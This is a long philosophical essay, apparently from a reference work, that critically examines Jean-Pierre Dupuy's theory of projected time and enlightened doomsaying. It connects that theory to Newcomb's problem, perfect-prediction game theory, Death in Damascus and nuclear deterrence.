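Claims of this sort are hard to judge. Philosophers call a statement about how the past would have been different if the present were different a "backtracker", and Fisher, in *Counterlegal dependence and causation's arrows*, notes that David Lewis's influential theory does not handle such statements well. Dupuy is therefore not breaking any settled rule. But the dependence he describes needs a very good predictor, because an earlier forecast depends on what people do later only if the forecaster would have been right whatever they did. No climate scientist or intelligence agency is that good. Fourny (2017), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, equates this dependence with statistical correlation, which has no direction in time, but correlation is not enough. A falling barometer is strongly correlated with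 an earlier drop in air pressure, yet if someone pushed the needle down with a finger, it would not follow that the pressure had dropped.

The word "fixed" also raises a problem. According to Shores, Dupuy means that the future would be the same however different the present was, as in the story of Oedipus. His parents abandon him as a baby, and he later flees the couple who raised him, but he still kills his father and marries his mother. Shores asks how the present can cause a future that does not depend on it. The example of the boys at the window shows that this is possible, but also why it is discouraging, since neither boy could have saved the window by not throwing his stone.

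In a weaker sense, "fixed" could mean that people take the announced future as given when they decide how to react. The steelmaker treats Massé's plan this way, but his choice still matters, because the announced growth would not arrive if enough firms refused to build. Dupuy seems to need the strong sense for people to find the catastrophe inescapable, but only the weak sense leaves them anything to do about it.

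### Necessity after the event

Dupuy tries to reconcile the two by saying that a catastrophe becomes necessary only when it happens: "it is in occurring that it begins to have always been necessary". Until then, it may still fail to happen. Once it has happened, it becomes true that it could never have failed to happen.

Dupuy thinks ordinary people already see misfortune this way. After her husband dies in a car crash, a widow may feel that his death was bound to happen, though she had no such feeling when he left that morning. Dupuy finds the same attitude in tragedy, where a killing can look like both an accident and fate. Oedipus kills his father at a crossroads, for example, and Meursault, the hero of Albert Camus's *The Stranger*, shoots a man under the Algerian sun.

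After an event, people often feel that it was bound to happen, but the feeling is poor evidence that it was. Psychologists regard a similar tendency, hindsight bias, as a mistake, because people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Cicero discusses the example of the Roman general Scipio. If someone murdered Scipio in his bedroom, then "Scipio will be murdered" was true the day before. Cicero says that people who call such truths unchangeable are only explaining what words mean and have not proved that fate rules events. The killer could have stayed at home, and then the sentence would have been false all along.

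Cicero's point weakens the case for projected time. On his view, the future can be real without being necessary, which is enough to answer the fallacy about John's debt. But a real future contains a flood only if there is going to be one, so someone can come to believe that the future is as real as the past without learning whether a flood is coming.

Since the necessity appears only after the disaster, Dupuy asks people to speak from a date after it, as Noah does. A modern prophet might say, "By 2100 the nuclear war will have taken place." The speaker imagines looking back from 2100 on a war that was, in Dupuy's phrase, "at once necessary and improbable". As Shores reconstructs the method, only the later date is fixed, and the war could come at any time before it.

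If 2100 arrives and there has been no war, the prophecy appears to have been false. Shores reports Dupuy's answer that the truth of statements about what must or may happen depends on when people make them, so the prophecy can be true in 2030 and become false in 2100. A simpler description is that it was false in 2030 too and nobody knew. Shores also asks what the survivors should do next. They could announce a new catastrophe for 2200, but a growing record of failed prophecies would look much like a set of branching possible futures that history never took.

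### Useful rather than true

Dupuy's general reply to such objections is that a theory of time does not have to be true. According to Shores, he said in a 2013 talk at Stanford that a metaphysics must be consistent and should be "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand. His model is the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that people choose one geometry over another because it is more convenient. Fourny similarly says that theorists of choice can drop the assumption that past events are independent of present decisions and get a different but consistent theory of rationality, just as mathematicians can replace one of Euclid's axioms and get a different but consistent geometry.

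The comparison helps to show that Dupuy's approach is consistent, but does little to show that it is useful. A carpenter who treats the ground as flat and a navigator who treats the Earth as a sphere can check their results by seeing whether the shelf fits or the ship arrives. Dupuy's theory is supposed to be useful because it affects people's motives. A false rumour of burglars is useful in that sense if it makes residents lock their doors, but it doesn't show how many burglars there are.

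Shores has doubts about whether projected time motivates people. As he reads Dupuy, the method works only if people coordinate around one shared image of the future. Massé could rely on steelmakers wanting to sell steel, but companies that profit from oil and coal have no similar reason to join a plan against climate change, and people who notice this may give up. Shores prefers a branching future because it reminds the weaker side that the outcome is still undecided.

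The theory can also undermine the caution it is meant to encourage. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, concludes that in a world where the possible and the actual coincide, a country able to kill a billion people has "as it were" already killed them. He intends this as a condemnation of nuclear weapons. But the same rule implies that a weapon that never kills anyone could never have done so. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and had dismantled them by the early 1990s without using any. In projected time, those bombs could never have killed anyone, so dismantling them made nobody safer.

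### The idle argument

An ancient objection to fate threatens the method more directly. The Stoics believed that everything happens by fate, and their opponents replied with what came to be known as the idle or lazy argument. Bailly, in *Stoicism*, a set of university course notes, lays it out in steps:

1. If it is fated that you will recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
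2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So calling a doctor makes no difference.

The same reasoning would make any action pointless, including building an ark.

Chrysippus replied that some events are fated together with the actions that lead to them. In Cicero's example, if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. The first step of the argument is then false, because the patient would not have recovered without the doctor.

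Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will* quotes a modern critic, Keith Seddon, who objects that on this account the call to the doctor was fated too, so it is hard to see how the patient was free. That may be right, but it is an objection about freedom. The idle argument was supposed to show that acting is pointless, and Chrysippus has explained why it is not.

His reply fits Massé's planning very well. The growth in the plan is, in a sense, fated together with the furnaces and factories that produce it, so a steelmaker who asks why he should build anything if growth is coming anyway has misunderstood the forecast.

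The reply does not work in the same way when the fated event is the one to be avoided. The patient who calls the doctor helps his prophecy come true, but a villager warned of a fated flood can only help herself by making the forecast false. A flood can be fated together with the neglect of a dyke, but not with the dyke that stops it. A villager who believes the forecast must therefore believe that nobody will repair the dyke in time. If she repairs it and the village stays dry, the forecast was wrong.

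Chrysippus's argument still helps people who cannot stop a disaster but can survive it. Noah's carpenter offers to build an ark, hoping to falsify the prophecy that everyone will die rather than to prevent the flood. The flood is fated, and survival may be fated together with the ark. A coastal town that treats half a metre of sea-level rise as inevitable also has good reason to raise its houses. But the argument doesn't help against a disaster that leaves no survivors, which is the kind that worries Dupuy most.

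In the introduction to the English edition of *The War That Must Not Occur*, his book on nuclear war, Dupuy writes that the necessity of a catastrophe "in no way amounts to fatalism", because people may be able to postpone it for ever. Shores describes a simplified version of the method in which the catastrophe is certain but has no date, and people keep pushing it back. Postponement is a much better answer to the idle argument. Everyone is certain to die, but it is still sensible to call a doctor, because a later death is better than an earlier one.

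But people have overwhelming evidence that they are mortal, and it is less clear why a nuclear war should be certain. Dupuy suggests that the world has escaped one so far by luck and that luck eventually runs out. War would be nearly certain if the danger stayed the same. With a 10 per cent risk in every decade, the chance of avoiding war would be about 35 per cent over one century and about half a per cent over five. If people halved the risk each decade, however, the chance of never having a war would be about 81 per cent. Dupuy would reject this calculation, because he thinks probability has no valid use here, but he offers no other way to show that luck must run out.

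Postponing the war forever also conflicts with Dupuy's theory. A war that people always postpone is in neither the present nor the future, so it is impossible in projected time. Dupuy responds by adding a small probability, epsilon (ε), that prevention fails.

### Believing something because it is useful

Even if a theory is consistent and useful, people must also be able to believe it. Dupuy says that we must regard the catastrophe as necessary because otherwise we would not be motivated enough to delay it. This gives us a reason to want the belief, but no evidence that it is true. If someone offered you 1,000 euros to believe that it was raining, you would have an excellent reason to want that belief, but you could not form it while looking at a dry street. You could only say that it was raining and act as if it were.

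Perhaps people can prepare for a catastrophe without believing it will happen, as they might take an umbrella without believing it will rain. Dupuy often writes that people must "assume" the worst will happen, and he wants every alert from a nuclear early-warning system treated as though it were true. Office workers follow a similar rule when they leave the building at every fire alarm, though most of them expect a false one. Their rule is sensible because going outside is only a small inconvenience. It could be disastrous if the response to an alert were to launch missiles. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm.

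People can easily and sincerely act as though something were true, but doing so does not solve the problem Dupuy started from. He said that people fail to act because they do not believe what they know, and the office workers do not believe in the fire. If following a rule is enough, they can adopt a rule about worst cases and do not need a new theory of time. If they have to believe, telling them that the belief is useful will not help. A government could hide this reason and announce that the catastrophe was certain, but it would be deceiving the public, and anyone who had read Dupuy would know it.

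Noah's performance suggests that a warning can also work by making the danger feel real. His neighbours see a man in mourning and imagine their own deaths, without adopting a theory of time. A person can vividly imagine a disaster without believing that it must happen, just as a reader can be frightened by a novel. Vivid imagination may be the most workable part of Dupuy's method, and it is compatible with an open future.

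Massé's steelmaker can sincerely believe that growth is coming, because he sees other firms building furnaces and factories. This evidence makes his belief well founded as well as useful. By contrast, the more people act on a belief that catastrophe is coming, the less reason they have to hold it.

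## Prediction and choice in Newcomb's problem and in games

Projected time grew out of a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, which is about money, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Philosophers are still split into two camps over it, and Dupuy's theory of time supports one of them.

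### Two boxes

A transparent box contains 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box contains either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. A player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor studied the player and forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In the version in *Contingent Free Choice*, she has made a thousand such predictions, all correct. The player knows all this, and nobody can now change what is in the boxes.

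The argument for taking one box is that everyone who did so got a million, while everyone who took both got a thousand. The player has no reason to think she will be the exception.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already left, so the choice cannot change what is in them. If the opaque box contains the million, the player gets $1,001,000 by taking both instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. She is $1,000 better off either way, and a friend who could see into the opaque box would always tell her to take both.

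The two arguments can conflict even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose she is right with probability R, whichever choice the player makes. People who take one box then win R × 1,000,000 dollars on average, and people who take both win 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000 dollars. The first figure is larger when R exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

### Three ways to value a choice

Each argument belongs to a general theory. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the option that would be the best news, meaning the one that goes with the best results on average. Under causal decision theory, they should consider only what their choice would cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probability of an outcome depends on the choice, and causal theorists take this dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential.

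The difference is clearest in a medical example that Sjölander (2026) uses to define the two theories in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Some people carry a gene that makes them likely to smoke and also likely to get cancer. In the usual version, smoking itself does no harm. Smokers still get cancer more often than other people, so giving up would be a sign of lower risk. But it would not remove the gene, and most philosophers think that a smoker in this imaginary world who enjoys cigarettes should carry on. Newcomb's problem has produced no such agreement. Sjölander complains that philosophers often declare one theory better without saying what it means for a theory to do well.

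Dupuy worked on these cases long before he wrote about catastrophe. Dupuy (1994), in *Temps et rationalité*, compares the smoker with the Calvinists described by the sociologist Max Weber. The Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save, yet they worked hard, because they took success in work as a sign that God had chosen them. Dupuy writes that people who choose in this way grant themselves a power over the past and observe themselves as if from outside. The Calvinists are an encouraging example for him because their belief in fate made them more active. But a smoker who quits in order not to have the gene reasons in much the same way, so Dupuy needs a means of telling good cases from bad ones.

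Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, describes a third theory. Like a causal theorist, he asks what would happen if the player chose differently. A causal theorist says that the chance p that the opaque box is full would be the same whatever the player did, so taking one box is worth p × 1,000,000 dollars and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more. Fourny says that if the player had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000 dollars and taking both is worth 1,000. Evidential theory gives the same figures for a perfect predictor, but it derives them from correlations rather than from what would have happened. On Fourny's theory the smoker can keep smoking, since the gene would have been there anyway.

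In projected time, the future is fixed and past forecasts depend counterfactually on it, so the player in Newcomb's problem should take one box. She should take both in occurring time, where the past stays the same whatever she does. Dupuy thinks the fixity of the past can be questioned. He says Diodorus Cronus showed that three principles cannot all be true: the past is fixed, the possible cannot give rise to the impossible, and the future is open.

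Fourny and colleagues think that both choices are rational and that the puzzle leaves out the fact needed to decide between them. People on both sides expect the predictor to be right, but they disagree about whether she would also have been right if the player had chosen differently, and no record of correct predictions, however long, can settle that.

### A game of trust

The same disagreement appears in games where one person has to anticipate another. Suppose Mary can lend Peter some money to invest. They will never meet again, and no court would enforce a promise. The payoffs are as follows.

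| Outcome | Mary | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Mary keeps her money | 0 | 0 |
| Mary lends it and Peter shares the profit | 1 | 1 |
| Mary lends it and Peter keeps everything | −1 | 2 |

Economists usually solve such a game by backward induction, working back from the last decision to the first. Once Peter has the money, he can get 2 by keeping everything and only 1 by sharing, so he will keep everything. Mary can work this out, and she prefers 0 to −1, so she does not lend. Both get 0, although both would have preferred 1.

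Fourny and colleagues assume instead that the players are transparent to each other. Each would have correctly foreseen the other's choice, whatever it was, and both know this. They then ask whether each outcome could still happen if everyone knew it was coming. Betrayal could not, because Mary would have foreseen it and kept her money, leaving Peter with nothing to run off with. They compare this to a time traveller who kills his own grandfather and so is never born. With betrayal ruled out, Mary gets 1 if she lends the money and 0 if she keeps it, so she lends it and Peter shares the profit. Knowing this outcome in advance gives neither of them a reason to act differently.

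Peter already has the money and could double his gain by leaving. To stay honest, he has to think that if he were going to leave, Mary would have known, and he would not have the money now. A player who takes one box in Newcomb's problem reasons the same way. Dupuy turns this reasoning into a moral rule, quoted by Fourny, that nobody should do something they could not have done if others had foreseen it.

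A *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* is a course of play that the players will follow even though they all know it in advance. It is therefore a fixed point, like the forecast of 600 visitors to the beach. To find it, Fourny and colleagues start from the first move. They cross out every outcome that an earlier player would have prevented by choosing a move sure to leave her better off, until one outcome remains.

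They also apply the method to a longer game, in which a referee adds a dollar to a pot at each turn and two players alternately decide whether to take the pot. The first player gets 1, 0, 3, 2 or 5 dollars if someone takes it at the first, second, third, fourth or fifth turn. Under backward induction, each player takes the pot one turn before the other would, so the first player ends the game at the first turn with 1 dollar. Under perfect prediction, the second player cannot take the pot at the second turn, because the first player would have foreseen getting nothing and taken 1 dollar at the first. The second player cannot take it at the fourth turn either, because the first player would have foreseen getting 2 dollars and taken 3 at the third. The pot therefore grows until the fifth turn, when the first player takes 5 dollars.

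It is odd to use one move to rule out another and then rule out the first as well. Peter refrains from betraying Mary because she would have kept her money, yet in the end she does not keep it. Fourny and colleagues reply that they assumed the betrayal only to derive a contradiction, which does not commit them to saying that Mary ever refuses. The logic is sound, but in projected time whatever never happens was never possible, so Mary could not have made the refusal that keeps Peter honest.

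### What the proofs cover

Dupuy conjectured in 2000 that an equilibrium of this kind would always exist and be unique and efficient. According to *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017), the proof dates from 2004 and became public ten years later. It applies to games with a finite number of moves in which players take turns, everyone sees all earlier moves, nothing depends on chance, and nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. Every such game has exactly one Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, and it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off.

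A player can also lose by being predictable. Suppose Peter would get 5 if Mary kept her money, perhaps because she would spend it in his shop, and the other payoffs stay the same. Under backward induction, Mary keeps the money and Peter gets 5. Under perfect prediction, she can rely on him to share, so she lends it and he gets 1. The result is still Pareto optimal because Mary prefers it, but Peter is 4 worse off because he is trustworthy.

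The proof does not extend fully to games in which people choose at the same time. In the best known of these, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the usual theory predicts that both will defect. In 1983 the writer Douglas Hofstadter argued that two perfectly rational players in identical positions must reach the same conclusion, so they should compare only the cases in which they act alike, and cooperate. He called this *superrationality*. He put a version of the dilemma to twenty people, including the columnist Martin Gardner, who noticed its resemblance to Newcomb's problem and then, with regret, defected. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent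 Equilibrium* (2018) credits Dupuy with seeing the link between the two problems in the 1990s, though the philosopher David Lewis had already argued for it in 1979.

Fourny extended perfect prediction to simultaneous games in which the players' positions differ. He found that such a game has at most one equilibrium under perfect prediction, and that some have none. Suppose Anna and Ben must choose separately between a concert, which she prefers, and a film, which he prefers. Each values going to their own favourite together at 4, going to the other's favourite together at 3, going to their own favourite alone at 2, and going to the other's favourite alone at 1.

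Anna can get at least 2 by going to the concert, so she will not end up alone at the film. This means that if she goes to the film, Ben must be there too and she gets 3, so she would not accept being alone at the concert. Only the two evenings together remain. Anna could now secure 4 by choosing the concert, which rules out the evening together at the film, and Ben could secure 4 by choosing the film, which rules out the evening together at the concert, so no outcome survives. In *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, Fourny (2019) covers games in which players see only some of the earlier moves, and again proves only that there is at most one equilibrium.

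The guarantee that an equilibrium exists does not apply to catastrophes, because millions of people decide how to respond to a forecast at roughly the same time, without seeing what the others have decided, and much of what happens next depends on chance.

### The boxes are already full

Causal theorists object that this gives the player a power she does not have. The predictor has already filled the boxes, and her choice cannot change what is in them. Fourny and colleagues claim only that the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice, not that the choice causes it. A causal theorist can answer that this dependence still needs to be shown, because people normally hold the past fixed when they ask what would happen if they acted differently. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella does not suppose that this morning's forecast would have been different if she had left it at home.

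Those who take one box often reply that they are richer. This is true, but the predictor paid them before they chose, based on what she expected them to do. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* argues that followers of either theory may miss out on money that followers of the other get, so being richer does not prove that someone chose well.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) tries to settle the matter by asking how a real predictor would work. He describes predictors who use statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age and school grades. Suppose people who studied physics take one box more often than other people, and the predictor goes by that. Taking one box will not change whether the player studied physics, so Neal concludes that the player should take both, even though the predictor is accurate enough for evidential theory to recommend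 one. Such a predictor would have made the same prediction whatever the player chose, so the prediction lacks the counterfactual dependence on the choice that Dupuy needs.

Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts. If the simulation were conscious, a person facing the boxes could not tell whether she was the real player or the simulated one. As the simulated player, she would cause the predictor to put the million in the box by choosing only that box. Because of this possibility, even causal theory would recommend taking one box. Fourny uses the same idea to explain his theory. The dependence he describes is plausible here, but it comes from ordinary causation, since the simulated choice occurs before the prediction.

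Nobody can predict people this well. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, called even a version with a 90 per cent accurate predictor a "science-fictional situation". Fourny and colleagues reply that perfect prediction need not be real, because players who believe in it will still reach the equilibrium. Fourny compares such players to young children, who lie badly because they think that everyone knows what they know. But Mary is safe only if Peter holds this belief, and if he stops holding it after she has lent him the money, he will keep everything. Fourny also suggests that ordinary players could use the theory to find a good outcome and then sign a binding contract. That would help, but a contract works by changing what Peter gains from betrayal, so no one would need to believe anything unusual about time.

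### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem and the trust game, people who foresee their own choice have no reason to change it. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, describe a case in which a person does have a reason. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

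Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, which someone wrote weeks in advance using very reliable predictions. The man dies if the book names the city where he will be. Suppose the predictions are right nine times in ten. If he is sure he will go to Aleppo, he must think there is a 90 per cent chance that the book names Aleppo, so under causal theory he should stay in Damascus. Once he is sure he will stay, the book probably names Damascus, and under the same theory he should leave. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, points out that Newcomb's problem does not produce this reversal. A player who becomes more confident that she will take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty, but she still prefers to take both.

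Armendt doesn't count this as a failure of causal theory. He thinks the man should keep revising his beliefs until they settle, which they do when he thinks he is equally likely to go to either city. The two cities then look equally good, and he can pick one. This solution is consistent but not very reassuring, because the causal calculation now gives him an even chance of surviving in either city, yet he knows that nine out of ten people in his position die. Tossing a coin would give him a real even chance if the book's author could not predict the toss.

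Some philosophers want a decision theory whose advice does not change as people make up their minds. Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory can offer this without giving up Savage's sure thing principle. Under that principle, anyone who would prefer an option if some event happened, and would also prefer it if the event did not happen, should prefer it without knowing whether the event happens. The argument for taking both boxes has the same form, since taking both is better whether the opaque box is full or empty.

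Evidential theory gives steady but bleak advice in the Damascus case. According to an Alignment Forum page also called *Death in Damascus*, an evidential theorist regards the man as doomed in either city and tells him to spend his last day wherever is more comfortable. The page also points out that Death could not truthfully give everyone this warning. If a man would die only by staying in Damascus, the warning might make him leave for Aleppo and survive.

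### From a perfect predictor to the public

People who believe a prophet of doom are in a similar position to the man, because foreseeing what they will do keeps giving them a reason to do something else. A forecast of flooding gives a town's residents a reason to repair their dyke. If they then become confident that their neighbours will do the work, each has a reason to stay at home, and the danger returns.

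The town is much better off than the man because its forecaster is fallible, so the residents can still save themselves. Death's book would probably have been right whichever city the man chose. A perfect forecast would be easier for the residents to believe, but they could not escape what it predicted.

The theory does not support announcing the flood. Suppose repairing the dyke costs the town 1 and a flood would cost it 10. Fourny and colleagues would rule out the flood as they rule out Peter's betrayal, because people who foresaw it would have prevented it. In equilibrium, the town repairs the dyke and stays dry. Backward induction gives the same answer without any assumption about prediction, because the town does not have to rely on anyone keeping a promise. Perfect prediction makes a difference only when the danger comes from other people's choices.

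It could therefore matter for a treaty on weapons or carbon emissions, where each government fears that the others will cheat. Some of the reasoning still holds when prediction is imperfect. Suppose Peter decides in advance whether to be honest and always keeps to his decision, and Mary judges which he has chosen with accuracy R. She lends only if she thinks he is honest. Honesty then earns him R on average and cheating earns him 2 × (1 − R), so honesty earns more if she is right more than two thirds of the time. The accuracy required rises with the gain from cheating. If cheating were worth 10 instead of 2, she would have to be right more than about 91 per cent of the time.

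Causal theorists can accept this calculation, because Peter settles his character before Mary judges it and so influences what she does. A government can likewise earn trust by keeping its promises and letting inspectors in. But it gains nothing by reasoning that a forecast published last year would have been different if it had acted differently today. An individual citizen has even less reason to think this way, because climate models are based on the behaviour of whole populations, and no forecaster would have changed a figure over one household's decision to insulate its roof. Neal similarly thinks that voters in a large election should consider only what their own vote will cause.

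## Why a heeded warning refutes itself, and Dupuy's solution

A climate forecast can change what millions of households do, and it may then stop being correct, which is what a prophet of doom hopes for. Suppose a hydrologist tells a river town that it will flood in the spring. If the residents believe her and raise the dyke, the town stays dry and her forecast turns out to be false. If they ignore her, the town floods and her forecast is correct, but it has helped nobody.

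If she instead announces that the town will stay dry, the residents leave the dyke alone and the town floods. Each announcement produces the opposite outcome, so neither is a fixed point. This holds as long as the residents believe whatever she tells them, act on it and always succeed. Dupuy relaxes the last condition.

He agrees that the catastrophe itself cannot be the fixed point. Shores gives two of his reasons in *Diabolical Diagramming*. A catastrophe that people fix in the future and later avoid would be both fated and not fated, and people who thought it was fated might do nothing to avoid it.

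### The judge who kills future criminals

Dupuy illustrates the paradox with the killer judge, who executes people for crimes they are destined to commit. Because they die first, they never commit the crimes, so the judge has killed innocent people. In Voltaire's *Zadig*, a hermit drowns a boy of fourteen and tells the horrified Zadig that the boy would have murdered his aunt within a year. Dupuy also quotes a line from Steven Spielberg's film *Minority Report*, to the effect that it isn't the future if somebody stops it.

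In occurring time, the hermit can defend drowning the boy by saying that the boy would have killed his aunt if he had lived. The drowning does not make this false. Zadig could object that nobody can know such a thing, or that nobody deserves to die for it, but he could not accuse the hermit of contradicting himself. In projected time, the defence fails because a murder that never happens was never possible.

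Dupuy knows that the ordinary view of time offers this way out, but he dismisses that view as a "supermarket metaphysics", in which possible futures are laid out like goods to choose from. He thinks a prophet has to announce what will actually happen, and the contradiction arises partly from that requirement. Even if the future is open, though, a practical difficulty remains. When a journalist asks the hydrologist how likely a flood is this spring, her answer has to allow for what the residents will do after they read it.

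The Philip K. Dick story behind Spielberg's film is about this difficulty. A police chief who uses three clairvoyants to catch murderers in advance learns that he is going to kill a man. The first clairvoyant foresaw the murder. The second foresaw that the chief would read the first report and hold back. The third foresaw that he would read the second report and kill after all. Each clairvoyant correctly foresaw what he would do if he knew only the earlier reports, and a further report could have changed his mind again.

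### Barring an accident

Dupuy builds his solution on Massé's planning, in which officials looked for a picture of the future attractive and credible enough that people would act to bring it about. He adapts this into a maxim for doomsayers: they need an image of the future "sufficiently catastrophic to be repulsive" and credible enough to make people block it. Dupuy admits that this maxim refutes itself, because if people succeed in avoiding that future, it was never the future, and they cannot have been coordinating around it. He then adds a clause saying that people's actions will block the catastrophe "barring an accident".

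Dupuy reasons that in projected time, people can fear only what belongs to the actual future. If prevention worked perfectly, the catastrophe would not be part of that future, so people would have nothing to fear and would stop preventing it. Some chance of failure must therefore remain. Dupuy calls this probability epsilon (ε) and describes it as weak or very weak. Because of ε, the catastrophe is part of the future, so people fear it and act to prevent it, and they succeed with probability 1 − ε.

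He adds that this is not true when ε is zero. A one-in-a-million chance of failure leaves people almost perfectly safe, but with no chance of failure the threat loses its force and no longer protects them.

Dupuy denies that ε is a chance in the usual sense, because that would mean a fork in time, with success on one branch and failure on the other. He compares the failure to a slip of the pen, an error that is already in the text. He says the fixed point is a "superposition of two states", one in which the catastrophe occurs by accident and one in which it does not. The term comes from quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a combination of states until somebody measures it. Dupuy opens his talk with Werner Heisenberg's principle, whose German name can mean either uncertainty or indeterminacy, and says he prefers indeterminacy. So ε is supposed to describe an indeterminacy in the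 future itself, which no research could remove.

Dupuy applies the same idea to deterrence in *MAD Made World*, an English adaptation of one of his essays on nuclear war, published in Inference. In his account, a fixed future contains both all-out war and its absence. Deterrence has a chance of working because that future contains the war, but the two sides are not bound to destroy each other, since it also contains the war's absence.

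The comparison with physics adds little. Physicists have a reason to describe a particle as being in two states at once instead of saying that they don't know which state it is in. Electrons sent one at a time through a screen with two slits build up a striped pattern that would not appear if each had simply gone through one slit or the other. Dupuy describes no comparable evidence, and no observation would turn out differently if ε were an ordinary chance that prevention fails. Indeterminacy also doesn't require a fixed future. On most accounts, no amount of research could tell us whether a particular radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, yet both outcomes are possible.

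The added clause also makes the forecast hard to refute, because the doomsayer can blame a flood on an accident and credit prevention if the town stays dry. Dupuy tells of a French polling institute that announced in January 1995 that if Édouard Balladur won the presidency that spring, people could say the result had been settled in advance. Jacques Chirac won, and Dupuy remarks that the prophecy was, paradoxically, still correct. It was correct only because no election result could have proved it wrong. A doomsayer who adds "barring an accident" risks being wrong only if she also gives ε a value, which others can compare with the results of many similar warnings.

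Even sympathetic readers disagree about what the solution is. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek takes up the idea of superposition in *The Philosophical Salon*, but he calls the catastrophe the fixed point, towards which history drifts unless people interrupt it. Dupuy rules out this reading in his Stanford talk, but he comes close to it in *Anders et la menace nucléaire*, where he writes that a nuclear apocalypse will necessarily happen and that only its date is open.

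Ordinary probability can reconcile the two versions. If the yearly chance of nuclear war stays at 0.1 per cent, war is very unlikely in any one year but certain eventually, which fits Dupuy's description of it as both necessary and improbable.

### A threat too terrible to carry out

Dupuy took the idea of ε from nuclear strategy. In the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur*, he writes that nuclear war gave him the template for projected time. The strategy is mutually assured destruction (MAD), under which each side leaves its own population exposed to retaliation so that neither can gain by striking first. Dupuy recounts that Bill Clinton, in Moscow in June 2000, tried to reassure Vladimir Putin about a planned American missile shield. In Dupuy's paraphrase, Clinton told Putin that Russia could still get through the shield and destroy the United States after an American first strike.

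Critics of MAD doubted that anyone would carry out the threat. A president who has already lost several cities gains nothing by killing millions of people in another country and perhaps ending human life. The enemy can work this out, so the threat should not deter him. Strategists have suggested that a leader could solve the problem by appearing mad. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to stop the war.

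Dupuy is more interested in another objection, which resembles the paradox of the heeded warning. Prison deters thieves partly because they see other thieves go there. Dupuy concludes that any deterrent works only if it sometimes fails, since the failures show people how crimes are punished. But nuclear deterrence must not fail even once. If it never fails, nobody ever sees a country carry out its threat, and the threat stops being believable.

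Some theorists replied that nuclear weapons deter simply by existing, whatever anyone threatens or intends. David Lewis wrote that you don't tangle with tigers. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought deterrence worked well partly because of "the lurking fear that in some massive confrontation crisis it may fail". Dupuy calls this a way of turning annihilation into fate, but he sees that fate alone does not help, because if annihilation really were our fate, deterrence would have failed.

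Dupuy's solution relies on near misses. McNamara believed that the world had come close to nuclear war many times. Dupuy says these occasions gave the threat its power, though most people would count them as failures of deterrence. The fated catastrophe happens only if there is an accident, and there may not be one. He advises people to stay close enough to the catastrophe to remember the danger, but far enough away to avoid it. They should believe in fate, he writes, exactly as one believes in a fiction. This is a surprising concession, since he wants the catastrophe to be as real as the past.

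The economist Thomas Schelling had already explained, without any special theory of time, how the risk of an accident could make a threat credible. As the economist Jean Drèze recalls in The India Forum (2025), an American threat to launch a massive first strike was no longer credible once the Soviet Union could strike back. In a confidential 1959 paper for the RAND Corporation, Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". No sane leader would choose mutual destruction, but a leader can enter a confrontation that may get out of hand. This threat is believable because nobody has to decide to carry it out. For example, nobody can tell whether an approaching ballistic missile carries a nuclear warhead until it lands, and Dupuy notes that Russia's official policy is to treat any such missile as a nuclear attack. A conventional missile could therefore start a nuclear war that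 neither side wanted.

To put Schelling's idea in numbers, suppose an invader would gain 1 by seizing a province and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If invading brings more than a 0.1 per cent chance of war, the expected loss exceeds the gain, and the invader should stay at home. If the chance is 0.05 per cent, it should invade. The invader's decision therefore changes at 0.1 per cent, not at zero. Dupuy's claim about ε = 0 would be right if the loss were infinite, since any chance of war would then outweigh any gain. But as Rendall pointed out, infinite losses make it impossible to choose between almost any two policies.

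The source of the risk of war also matters. An invader has reason to hold back only if invading makes war more likely than staying at home does. A false alarm on a quiet night, like the one Petrov dealt with in 1983, endangers both countries however well they behave, so it gives neither a reason to behave better. Radar that produces fewer such alarms makes everyone safer without weakening deterrence. Dupuy's ε does not separate these two risks. In projected time, an invasion that never happens was never possible, so nobody can ask how likely war would have been if it had happened. If accidents keep the peace, better radar would seem to weaken it.

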